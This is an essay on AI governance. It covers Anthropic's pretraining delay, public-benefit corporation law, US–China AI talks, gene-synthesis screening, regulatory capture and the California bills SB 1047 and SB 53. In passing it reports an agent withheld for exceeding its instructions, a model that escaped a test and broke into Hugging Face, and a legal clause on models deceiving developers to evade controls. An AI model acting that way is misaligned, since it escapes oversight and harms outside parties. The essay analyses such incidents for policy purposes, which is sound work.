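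### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks in pretraining its next frontier model is more useful evidence of what a company will do voluntarily, because Amodei says no incident prompted it. Rojas (2026) noted in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the delay does not affect the models Anthropic already sells, so customers lose nothing for now.

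A six-week delay could still use up nearly half of a three-month lead. Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Losing these people might slow its capability research for longer than the delay lasts. The company says it has used the time to fix more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026).

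Outsiders can't tell how much Anthropic has given up. Archimedes, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one batch of models and would have spent these weeks on later stages of training anyway. Anthropic's announcement doesn't rule this out. The transfer of staff is better evidence of a sacrifice than the delay, since a company would not normally move its senior model builders to other work just because one stage of training had ended. METR's evaluators could check the original training schedule if Anthropic shared it.

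By 3 December it was too early to know whether rivals would respond to Anthropic's delay. OpenAI and Hassabis both made statements on the day it was announced, but neither promised a matching delay. GPT-6.2 Astra had gone on sale after the delay began but before Anthropic announced it.

### What investors and directors can demand

Anthropic announced its delay less than two weeks after its stock market debut. Its shares had fallen below their $83 offer price the week before, but they rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence that shareholders approve of slowing down. They may have decided that a six-week delay hardly mattered, or that the laws Amodei proposed that day would burden competitors more than Anthropic. Delaying a model that nobody can buy yet also takes nothing from this year's revenue, and shareholders might react quite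 differently to a year without a new model.

UNN says Anthropic's own 14-day wait is short partly because investors demand fast releases. That is plausible, but even a company without outside investors would hesitate to wait longer while its rivals were free to carry on.

OpenAI has put off its own listing until next year. Huamani and Chan reported in September that it was holding off while it continued its safety work. It still needs investors, and in November it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Investors who buy in at that price need OpenAI to grow enormously, so it is under pressure to keep advancing even as a private company without a daily share price.

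Directors have more legal freedom to resist this pressure than people often assume. In Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate, courts rarely overrule a business decision that directors made in good faith, on good information and without a conflict of interest. The directors of an ordinary company could defend a pause by arguing that a disaster would ruin the company. Their defense would be weaker if they admitted to sacrificing shareholders' money purely for the public's benefit. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a Delaware judge struck down a measure that the founders of the advertising site Craigslist had adopted against a minority shareholder. He ruled that they could not justify it as a way to preserve the site's public-service culture rather than its value to shareholders.

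Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both public benefit corporations, whose directors have to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. Their directors could therefore openly accept lower profits to make AI safer. But the law doesn't require them to favour safety, and only shareholders can sue over how they strike the balance. In a listed company, those shareholders need to hold at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Directors who choose to race are therefore almost as well protected as those who choose to pause.

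OpenAI accepted stricter terms when it restructured in 2025. It agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that its directors would consider only its mission, not shareholders' returns, when deciding questions of safety and security. The safety committee of the foundation that controls OpenAI can also halt a release, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists that committee among the bodies overseeing its safety decisions. The agreement removes a legal excuse for putting profit first, although the directors still have to judge for themselves how dangerous a model is.

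### Unsafe products and catastrophic risks

Zuckerberg doubts that a coordinated slowdown is needed, because companies already have reason to fix unsafe products. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra supports his view. Businesses won't pay for an agent that exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI had a commercial reason for the decision as well as a safety reason. Competition might also make models safer where customers notice the faults, because buyers would leave developers whose agents delete their files.

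This argument is weak for catastrophes, because most of the harm would fall on people other than the buyers. Hugging Face was the victim of another company's internal test, and no customer of OpenAI could have prevented the break-in by choosing a different product. Someone who switches to a safer model also remains exposed to the dangerous one as long as other people use it or its developer runs it. An individual buyer would therefore gain little by paying more for safety, even if everyone would be better off if all buyers did so. Zuckerberg's view applies well to unreliable products, but much less to a model that could do serious damage before anyone buys it.

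### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Governments could bring those outside an agreement into it, but Trump responded to Amodei's September essay by saying that "whoever wins AI wins". His officials have been more willing to talk. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported on 24 September that the two countries had just held a dialogue on AI, even as Trump publicly rejected guardrails.

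Over the next two days, both governments announced that the dialogue would continue and that they would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, but they described the dialogue's subject differently. The White House called it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, while China's State Council called it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

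Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This goes further than the understanding Xi reached with President Biden in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But the principle Bessent described concerns how armies use AI. It includes no means of checking compliance and would not slow the development of AI models.

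The two leaders disagreed more about rules for the industry. Xi called for more coordination to prevent safety risks and keep AI under human control. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported that on the same day, Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of the technology, but also said people had to be careful with it. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported promises of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough.

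Xi's words do not mean that China would accept a slowdown led by American companies. After Amodei's September essay, the state-run Global Times described his plan as an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", according to Alberto. The charge is exaggerated but has some basis. Amodei wants China to cooperate on safety while the United States restricts the chips China can buy, so Chinese officials have reason to suspect that slowing down would make the American lead permanent.

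Three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Washington restricted Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Whether slowing down would hand the lead to China

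Bessent argues that American companies must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he says attackers are already using. The argument is strongest for recursive self-improvement, because a Chinese company that automated AI research first might pull ahead quickly, and American evaluators would have no access to its models. Amodei shares this fear, which is one of his reasons for rejecting a halt.

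A halt would use up the American lead in 6 to 12 months, but the wait Amodei proposes would take far longer to do so. In the example based on METR's estimate of how much AI now speeds up Anthropic's research, a 60-day wait slows a company to 83% of its normal speed, so a six-month lead would last three years. With a 90-day wait, it would last just over two years.

The lead would disappear much faster if AI did most of the research. In the example where automation has cut the cycle to 30 days, a 60-day wait reduces a company's speed to 36% of normal. A Chinese rival six months behind, with equally automated research and no wait, would catch up in about nine months. So the rule would slow American companies only a little today, but a lot once AI does most of the research, which is the situation the rule is meant for. By then they would need China to accept a similar rule, or need to be confident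 that export controls had kept Chinese companies from automating research as much.

Bessent is confident about the export controls. He says the most advanced Nvidia chip that China can buy is the second-tier H200, and that few Chinese companies are ordering it because they are trying to build their own. He thinks their chips are "probably many years behind". If that is right, an American lead of years in chips has produced a lead of only months in AI models. But the controls may matter more in future, because a company that relies on AI systems as researchers needs a lot of computing power to run them.

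Anthropic's delay also suggests that slowing down can sometimes protect a lead. The company is delaying mainly to better secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. A foreign intelligence service that stole the weights of the best American model would close the gap at once. If six weeks of security work prevented such a theft, that work would do more to preserve the lead than six weeks of further training.

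### Gene-synthesis companies and the customers they turned away

Companies that make DNA to order have dealt with the problem of outsiders for much longer. Most customers are ordinary researchers, but someone could order the genes of a dangerous virus. In 2009, five large suppliers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members agreed to compare every gene order with a database of dangerous sequences, check who the customer was and keep records for eight years. The US government published its own guidance, also voluntary, the next year. The consortium later estimated that its members had about 80% of the world's gene-synthesis capacity.

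So competitors agreed on a safety standard that cost them money, without waiting for a law. But a supplier outside the consortium could skip the checks and charge less. Sarah Carter and Robert Friedman warned in *DNA Synthesis and Biosecurity* (2015) that screening would take up a growing share of suppliers' costs as the price of DNA fell, increasing the outsiders' advantage. Covering 80% of the market also removes less than 80% of the danger, because a buyer with bad intentions can look for a supplier in the other 20%.

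Membership did not guarantee good screening either. With the FBI's approval, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of MIT tested suppliers' screening by ordering disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 of them, and 36 shipped the fragments (*Evaluating the robustness of current nucleic acid synthesis screening*, 2024).

An agreement on the pace of AI could work with less complete coverage than gene synthesis screening needs. A lax DNA supplier is dangerous immediately, whereas an AI developer outside a slowdown first has to catch up with the leaders. The agreement would therefore gain some time even if it covered only the leading companies. An agreement to stop people using AI to make weapons would be much more like gene synthesis screening, because one sufficiently capable open-weight model without safeguards would be enough to defeat it.

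The US government tried to use its purchasing power to draw in the remaining DNA suppliers. In a 2024 framework, the White House told federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen their orders. In May 2025, Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework. Governments could similarly buy AI only from developers that let evaluators check their pace. That might persuade an American company that wants federal contracts, but it would have little effect on a Chinese developer that gives its models away.

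## Whether critics of AI companies owe a workable policy

A government that wants to change AI developers' behaviour, through conditions in its contracts or any other means, has to decide exactly what to demand. Many of the companies' critics give it little help, because they describe a danger, sometimes very well, without explaining who should do what about it.

The lack of a workable policy is a real weakness in criticism of AI companies. A legislator's aide who is convinced that the companies are gambling with everyone's lives still can't draft a bill without knowing which companies must act, what they must do and who would find out if they didn't. The companies, meanwhile, can respond with a gesture, such as publishing principles or setting up a committee, and critics who never said what would satisfy them will struggle to explain why this doesn't.

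Amodei made a related objection to the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause. He wrote in September that the question had always been "what would you do with the extra time?" The letter's signatories had already proposed that AI labs stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 and use the time to develop shared safety protocols, which independent experts would audit. The signatories also wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused.

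Amodei's main objection is that the models of 2023 were too weak for useful alignment research, and he may be right. But companies could also have spent the time working out how to check each other's training runs, which doesn't require an advanced model. Three years later, *Pacing the Frontier*, signed by company employees, said that the tools for a joint slowdown still did not exist.

### Why a critic might not need a plan

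Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* (1906) described filthy meat-packing plants and proposed socialism as the remedy. Congress ignored that proposal, but it passed a meat inspection law within months of the book's publication, after President Theodore Roosevelt sent two investigators to Chicago and they confirmed that conditions were revolting. Sinclair had described a harm that other people could check, and those people had the power and expertise to write a rule.

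Critics may be less able than AI companies to write a rule, because the companies hold the facts it would depend on. OpenAI measures perplexity on its own private code, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative about how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up. Outsiders would have to guess at a limit on either perplexity or the speedup. This lack of information excuses critics from naming a number, but not from making any demand, because they can ask for a law that makes companies disclose it.

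Insisting on a complete plan also favours whatever is already happening, because the companies didn't need one to start. Anthropic, for example, can hardly demand a full plan from people who want it to stop. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team there that stress-tests the company's alignment work, wrote in September that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" (Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*).

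The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) found a similar gap in Amodei's promise to stop if he ever concluded that nobody could build AI safely. Amodei did not explain why he thinks Anthropic can build it safely, or how he would find out if he were wrong.

Critics can also change a company without any law, through people it needs, such as staff and customers. Amodei relies on this when he asks new recruits to tell the rivals they rejected why they did so. In a 2024 interview, he said that after this happens five times, "the other company gets really sick of it" (Sukheja, in *Anthropic CEO says he asks new hires to tell rival companies*). They name the practice that won them over, so the rival knows what to copy even though the recruits haven't proposed a policy.

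A critic who only reports a danger owes good evidence for it. Anyone who wants the government to act on the danger, or to leave it alone, also owes an account of what would happen as a result.

### Eight questions for any proposal

A proposal is workable if a legislator or a group of companies could adopt it without having to invent its main parts. These questions test for that:

- **Duty-holder:** Who has to act?
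- **Trigger:** What starts the duty, and what ends it?
- **Measure:** How would anyone tell whether the duty-holder had complied?
- **Checker:** Who looks, and can the duty-holder dismiss them?
- **Sanction:** What happens after a breach?
- **Legal authority:** What law, contract or treaty allows the checking and the sanction?
- **Non-participants:** What happens if someone outside the rule carries on?
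- **Cost:** Who pays, and what does everyone give up?

A proposal can answer some of these questions by saying who will decide them, as Amodei does when he has an agency set capability thresholds. But if nobody is responsible for deciding a question, it remains unanswered.

The table applies the test to five positions, including one from a company and one from an opponent of new regulation.

| | Coxon's resignation statement | Sacks's case against an AI agency | Mowshowitz's review of Amodei's plan | MIRI's draft treaty | Altman and Brockman's post |
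|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty-holder | AI companies | No new duty | Frontier developers | Countries that join, and developers and chip owners in them | Every frontier developer |
| Trigger | None | None | Left to Amodei's outline | Training runs above set amounts of computation | Thresholds that nobody has set |
| Measure | None | None | Audited risk reports, which he fears companies could game | FLOP and numbers of chips | Perplexity and other tests |
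| Checker | None | None | Independent auditors, not yet chosen | An international body, helped by national intelligence | None |
| Sanction | None | None | Wants one but doesn't specify it | Trade restrictions and, at the extreme, force | None |
| Legal authority | None | Opposes a new one | Federal law, with states free to go further | A treaty and national laws | None |
| Non-participants | Fears a global race | China would not accept the same limits | Supports bills on chip controls | Pressure on countries that refuse to join | None |
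| Cost | Says a ban may be costly | Long queues and a handicap against China | Says little | A halt to frontier development | Says a pause has a competitive cost |

### Coxon's resignation and the limits of testimony

Jacob Coxon did pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years before he resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". According to Hindustan Times, he wrote that recent warning shots had made pacing agreements between American labs more viable, and that preventing a global race might take a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. He did not say who would impose the ban or when it would end.

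His statement is much more useful as testimony. Coxon reported that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives often tone this down in public. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he left two months before any of his shares would have vested, so it would be hard to accuse him of promoting Anthropic's valuation. Hubinger, who still worked at the company, backed him publicly and put the risk of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%.

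Coxon also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, but feared what it might do as the pressure grew (Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*). His account therefore supports concern about the companies' incentives more than a charge of misconduct.

Coxon named two companies and described what their employees believed, which gave Hubinger something specific to confirm. Another Anthropic safety researcher, Mrinank Sharma, had resigned in February with a letter about "a whole series of interconnected crises", which Gizmodo found vague and mostly undefined. A colleague could hardly have confirmed or denied a claim that general.

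Coxon also urged other researchers to consider calling for different conditions instead of just carrying on with their work. They can do that without a legislative proposal. Asking whether this appeal offers a workable policy is a poor way to judge it, because its success depends on what researchers then demand from their employers.

### Detailed plans and missing details

In August, Sacks called Amodei's proposed regulator "a DMV for AI", after the state motor vehicle departments that Americans associate with long queues. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026) quotes his warning that models would wait in line for approval while China accepted no such constraint. He addresses the burden of regulation and the problem of non-participants better than Altman and Brockman do. But he made this argument after the Hugging Face break-in, and objecting to an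 agency does not settle who should stop the next model that escapes from a test. An opponent of one rule doesn't have to write another, but he should say which existing law or commercial pressure would serve the same purpose.

Mowshowitz wants Amodei's rules to constrain developers in practice but doesn't know how to ensure that they would. He asks who would audit the reports, who would decide what goes in them, and who would judge whether they are good enough. These questions would help someone drafting a bill, even without answers. He also says that Anthropic should lead by explaining how to make testing and audits effective. That is a fair demand, because Anthropic knows more than he does about how a developer could evade them. He had already criticised one of Amodei's earlier essays for not making stronger calls to action (thezvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*).

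The most complete plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the non-profit where Yudkowsky and Soares work. Its technical governance team published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* in November 2025. The agreement would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require monitoring of smaller ones down to 10²². Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, released in 2023, which is roughly twenty times the cap.

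Under MIRI's plan, owners of more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in monitored facilities. Governments would ban research that brought superintelligence closer or made the agreement harder to verify. The United States and China would lead the coalition, and members could respond to dangerous projects outside it with escalating measures, up to and including force.

MIRI's team concedes that the political will for such an agreement does not exist, so a critic can answer nearly every question in the test and still have no chance of success soon. A detailed plan also gives opponents more to attack, since anyone can see how much computing it would forbid and how far the agreement's members might go to enforce the ban. A critic who only says that companies are reckless avoids those arguments. Legislators should therefore be careful not to assume that a vague critic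 is more moderate than one with a detailed plan.

OpenAI has far less excuse for leaving questions open than Coxon does, because it has the staff, data and lawyers to answer them. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that Altman and Brockman give governments no specific role and rely on standards agreed between companies. They also write that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. Without a way to tell when humanity is surrendering control, OpenAI could believe it had kept this promise whatever it built.

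Altman's defence, that this is a high-level idea whose details will matter, is reasonable for a new proposal. Vague critics use the same defence, and if it is acceptable from the head of OpenAI, it should also be acceptable from a former researcher with no company behind him.

Amodei's outline for legislation does better, because its five principles answer most of the eight questions. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* notes that the required risk assessments would cover models a company uses only internally as well as those it sells. But a rule can be ready to adopt and still be too weak. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, argues that nothing in the outline would stop progress from accelerating dramatically (Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026)).

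### The case that safety rules protect large companies

Sacks's charge of regulatory capture rests partly on the fixed costs of following rules, which burden small companies most. Suppose that audits, reports and the staff to prepare them cost $5 million a year. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $65 billion a year in the summer, so it would pay less than 0.01% of its revenue. A start-up with annual revenue of $10 million would pay half of its revenue.

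If start-ups can't pay, fewer of them will challenge the leaders, which can then charge more. The leaders also know most about the technology, so officials will ask for their advice on the rules, and the leaders have an incentive to recommend tests they already pass. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), by the policy adviser Eric Miller, compares this to letting makers of patented drugs design the approval process for cheaper generic copies. He argues that rules designed for a company of Anthropic's size would keep out a ten-person start-up, and that restrictions on open-weight models would push their users towards paid services like Anthropic's.

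The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* adds that slower progress would let the leading companies cut their enormous spending on training without fear that a more aggressive rival would overtake them. It also alleges that METR has ties to Anthropic. According to the article, METR gets some of its money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, Dario Amodei's sister.

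The usual answer to the argument about costs is to exempt small companies. Anthropic's framework of June 2026 would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research (The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*). Miller's ten-person start-up would almost certainly be exempt. For a company that had just passed the revenue threshold, the $5 million in the example would be 1% of its AI revenue, which is a burden but hardly prohibitive.

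The American Conservative replies with a Depression-era plan by Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric, to have trade associations keep prices high. The plan covered only firms with at least 50 employees, yet it helped inspire the cartels of the New Deal. The example shows that exempting small firms does not prevent large ones from colluding, but not that audits would have the same effect as price fixing. Buyers could also still turn to an exempt AI company that charged less.

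A common limit on progress may even help challengers catch up. But the leading companies could all save money while they waited, as The American Conservative says, and a start-up that hoped to reach the frontier would eventually face the same limit. An exemption also does little for a large developer of open-weight models, because the developer can't recall a model once people have downloaded it. Amodei says he wants rules to leave room for such models, but someone would have to write that into the rules.

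Kahn answers that plenty of regulated industries remain competitive. San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules, although he concedes that big chains probably find the rules easier to follow. The comparison helps rebut the claim that any regulation leads to monopoly, but it is less relevant to frontier AI, where computing costs already keep almost everyone out.

Economists call this mix of motives "bootleggers and Baptists", after the two groups that gained from bans on Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists supported the bans on principle, and bootleggers supported them because they sold more when the bars were shut. The bootleggers' profits were a reason to read the law carefully, but they didn't make the Baptists wrong about alcohol. Someone who accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture should likewise be able to point to the clause that shuts out its rivals and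 suggest how to change it.

People who want stricter rules worry about regulatory capture too. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project warn that case-by-case approval could let companies continue dangerous work with official backing. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, says that Anthropic's lobbyists have promoted only one federal bill, an industry draft from October that would have restricted the government's power to block dangerous models. He proposes that others write the strong bill Amodei describes and that Anthropic then say publicly whether it supports the bill. Common Dreams reports that Amodei has promised to make such legislation one of his top priorities, so Bullock's challenge would be an easy, public way to test that promise.

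### What criticism has changed without a law

Some of the best evidence that criticism alone can change companies comes from research on pollution. In *How Firms Respond to Being Rated* (2010), Aaron Chatterji, who later became OpenAI's chief economist, and Michael Toffel studied several hundred American companies. An agency that rated firms for socially responsible investors had begun to cover many more of them, so the researchers could compare newly rated companies with others. Newly rated companies that received poor environmental ratings later improved more than companies with better ratings or none.

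The raters had not proposed a law, but the improvement came mainly from companies in heavily regulated industries and those that could improve cheaply. The researchers also measured the improvement using toxic emissions figures that companies had to report by law. A bad rating may therefore work best when a regulator already oversees the company and outsiders can check whether it has improved. Neither condition mostly holds for AI companies, and slowing down is expensive.

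The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, asks outside experts to grade AI companies for its AI Safety Index. Grades rose between December 2024 and December 2025.

| Company | December 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C |
| xAI | D− | D |
| Meta | F | D |

The index might have encouraged some of this, but its indicators changed between the two editions, and several of the companies published safety frameworks that year because they had promised to at Seoul. Even in December 2025, no company scored above a D for existential safety, the part of the index that covers plans for controlling superhuman AI. That fits the pollution study, since publishing a document is much easier than solving alignment.

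Zach Stein-Perlman launched a similar scorecard, AI Lab Watch, in 2024. He listed what companies should do to make AI safer and scored them on whether they did it, which made his criticism unusually specific. He has since stopped updating it. A company may be able to ignore a scorecard run by one person until that person stops, but a bank can't do the same with its regulator.

The clearest success concerned a practice that OpenAI could end quickly and without legislation. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported for Vox that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to promise never to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Altman apologised the next day, and within a week OpenAI was releasing former employees from the promise. Piper had documents, the remedy was obvious, and OpenAI needed to keep the trust of the researchers it employed.

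In October, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI listed nine actions that he said had undermined Anthropic's commitment to safety. Amodei replied with nine decisions that he said had lost the company money or time. One, according to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), was to withhold its Mythos-class models from general release between February and June while it strengthened their safeguards against hacking. Amodei thought this had probably lost Anthropic much of a several-month lead.

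Calvin got a detailed answer from the chief executive, who also admitted that Anthropic could have handled some of his points better. But Anthropic had already made those nine decisions, so Calvin's list can't have caused them.

Coxon may have affected when Amodei called for a slowdown, or how warmly rivals responded, without changing what Amodei wanted. The call came four days after Coxon's resignation, by which time Coxon's post had more than 100 million views. But Amodei gave two other reasons, faster progress driven by AI and the attack on Hugging Face, and the leading companies had already been discussing a shared standards body. Fortune (2026) counts at least five notable resignations or mass statements over safety since 2023, so it would be hard to separate the effect of one from their accumulated effect.

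It is no easier to tell whether critics influenced Anthropic's six-week delay. Amodei said that the company wanted to hold itself to a higher standard of safety (WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). He didn't mention critics, but chief executives rarely credit them, so his silence is weak evidence that they had no influence. The delay also differs from what most of them had asked for. The 2023 signatories wanted every lab to pause for at least six months, while Anthropic has so far promised only to delay its own training by at least six weeks.

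## How criticism of AI companies has become law, or failed to

Legislatures publish their drafts, amendments and votes, so it is easier to see which parts of a complaint made it into law than which parts influenced a company's decisions. Since 2023, critics have made several major complaints about AI companies that legislators could act on, with very different results.

### Kingdon's account of how policy changes

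The political scientist John Kingdon interviewed people in and around the US government about health and transport policy for *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He concluded that three things have to come together before policy changes:

- **A recognised problem.** Officials come to see a condition as something they should fix, often because of a disaster or a striking new figure.
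- **An available proposal.** Specialists have worked out what to do, sometimes years before anyone in power wanted to hear about it.
- **A favourable political moment.** An election, a change of personnel or a shift in public mood makes action attractive.

Kingdon called the short period when all three are present a policy window. Advocates who start drafting only after a disaster tend to miss the window, so he thought successful advocates spend years getting people used to an idea.

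His account explains past outcomes better than it predicts future ones, because whether the window was open can be judged after the fact by whether the bill passed. He also treated the three elements as largely independent, which is doubtful for AI, because the same companies warn about the problem, draft proposals and lobby politicians. The account is more informative if one also asks who had the power to stop each proposal.

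### The 2023 pause letter

The open letter of March 2023, published four months after the release of ChatGPT, helped make advanced AI a recognised problem. It called for a halt of at least six months to training systems more powerful than GPT-4. But no American agency had the power to stop a training run, and the labs had no way to check whether their rivals had stopped.

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter, published more practical recommendations that April in *Policymaking in the Pause*. They included outside audits, controls on access to computing power, national AI agencies and liability for harm. Legislatures could have used these, but none had a bill ready.

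No lab paused training in response to the letter. In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers only to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and share their safety test results. That threshold was about five times the computation Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used for GPT-4, so the order would have applied only to models larger than GPT-4, the model named in the letter. President Trump cancelled the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

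The letter was only one of many influences on the officials behind the order, who had already negotiated voluntary commitments with the companies that summer. In Kingdon's terms, the signatories supplied a problem and a proposal, but the government responded to the problem with a much milder proposal.

### From OpenAI's exit agreements to whistleblower protection

OpenAI resolved the complaint about its non-disparagement terms by itself within weeks. That left a larger complaint about what employees could safely reveal. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity, but many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

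The signatories asked companies to make four commitments:

1. Not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or take away money employees have earned because they criticised the company.
2. To set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body.
3. To support a culture of open criticism.
4. Not to punish employees who reveal confidential information about risks publicly after other channels have failed.

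Scott Wiener, a California state senator, was already trying to pass an AI safety bill, SB 1047, that included whistleblower protection. After the governor vetoed it, Wiener put similar protection into SB 53, which has been in force since 1 January 2026.

SB 53 addresses the signatories' central complaint by protecting certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken the law. Developers may not use contracts or policies to prevent such reports. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

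But SB 53 protects fewer people than the signatories wanted. It covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who came across such a risk while making a model faster would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. SB 53 also excludes contractors, whom SB 1047 would have covered.

SB 53 leaves out the fourth commitment. The law protects employees who report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but not those who go to the press or to outside evaluators such as METR. It would therefore probably do little for the two researchers who believe OpenAI fired them over their communications with evaluators, even if they are right.

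Congress has not passed a federal equivalent. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced one in May 2025 with support from both parties.

### SB 1047 and the governor's veto

SB 1047, which Wiener introduced in February 2024, addressed nearly all the questions in the workability test. It would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP at a cost of more than $100 million. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing them.

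OpenAI, Google, Meta and many investors opposed the bill. Some argued that Congress should regulate such risks, and others that the bill would make developers of open-weight models responsible for what strangers did with those models. Several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi and Ro Khanna, also opposed it. Hinton and Musk supported it.

Wiener weakened the bill in August 2024 by removing a proposed state agency and criminal penalties for false statements to it, and by limiting the attorney general's power to sue before harm had occurred. Anthropic, which had asked for several of these changes, then told the governor, Gavin Newsom, that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The legislature passed the bill, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

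In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, and that smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also wanted rules based on more evidence, and asked a group led by the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Jennifer Tour Chayes and the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to advise on them.

### What SB 53 kept and what it dropped

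The experts' final report, published in June 2025, recommended more transparency about safety practices, independent assessment, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. It took no position on any bill, but Wiener used it to expand SB 53 the next month. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto.

| Subject | SB 1047, as vetoed | SB 53, as signed |
|---|---|---|
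| Safety plan | Write it, follow it and publish a redacted copy | Same for large developers |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No such ban |
| Shutdown | Must be able to shut a model down completely | Dropped |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | Dropped |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
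| Whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on safety risks |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for a repeat, for the most serious violations | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. All of them must publish a report when they release a new frontier model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety plan and, normally every three months, send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

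SB 53 uses the same computing threshold as SB 1047, although Newsom had criticised that bill for focusing on the largest models, so his stated objection can't fully explain the veto. The greater difference is that SB 1047 would have let the state argue that a model was too dangerous to release, whereas SB 53 mostly holds a company to its own plan. A company can still weaken its plan, as Anthropic could by dropping its promise to pause, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

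The penalties are small for these companies. Last summer, Anthropic was taking in $1 million about every eight minutes. Under SB 1047, a serious first violation involving a model that cost $1 billion in computing power could have brought a $100 million penalty.

The Hugging Face break-in also exposed a gap in SB 53's incident reporting rules. The law treats a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. A separate clause covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI could have argued that neither clause applied, so the law might not have required it to report the break-in that started this year's debate.

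### New York and Illinois

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 was tougher than the final law. It would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December only after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to SB 53.

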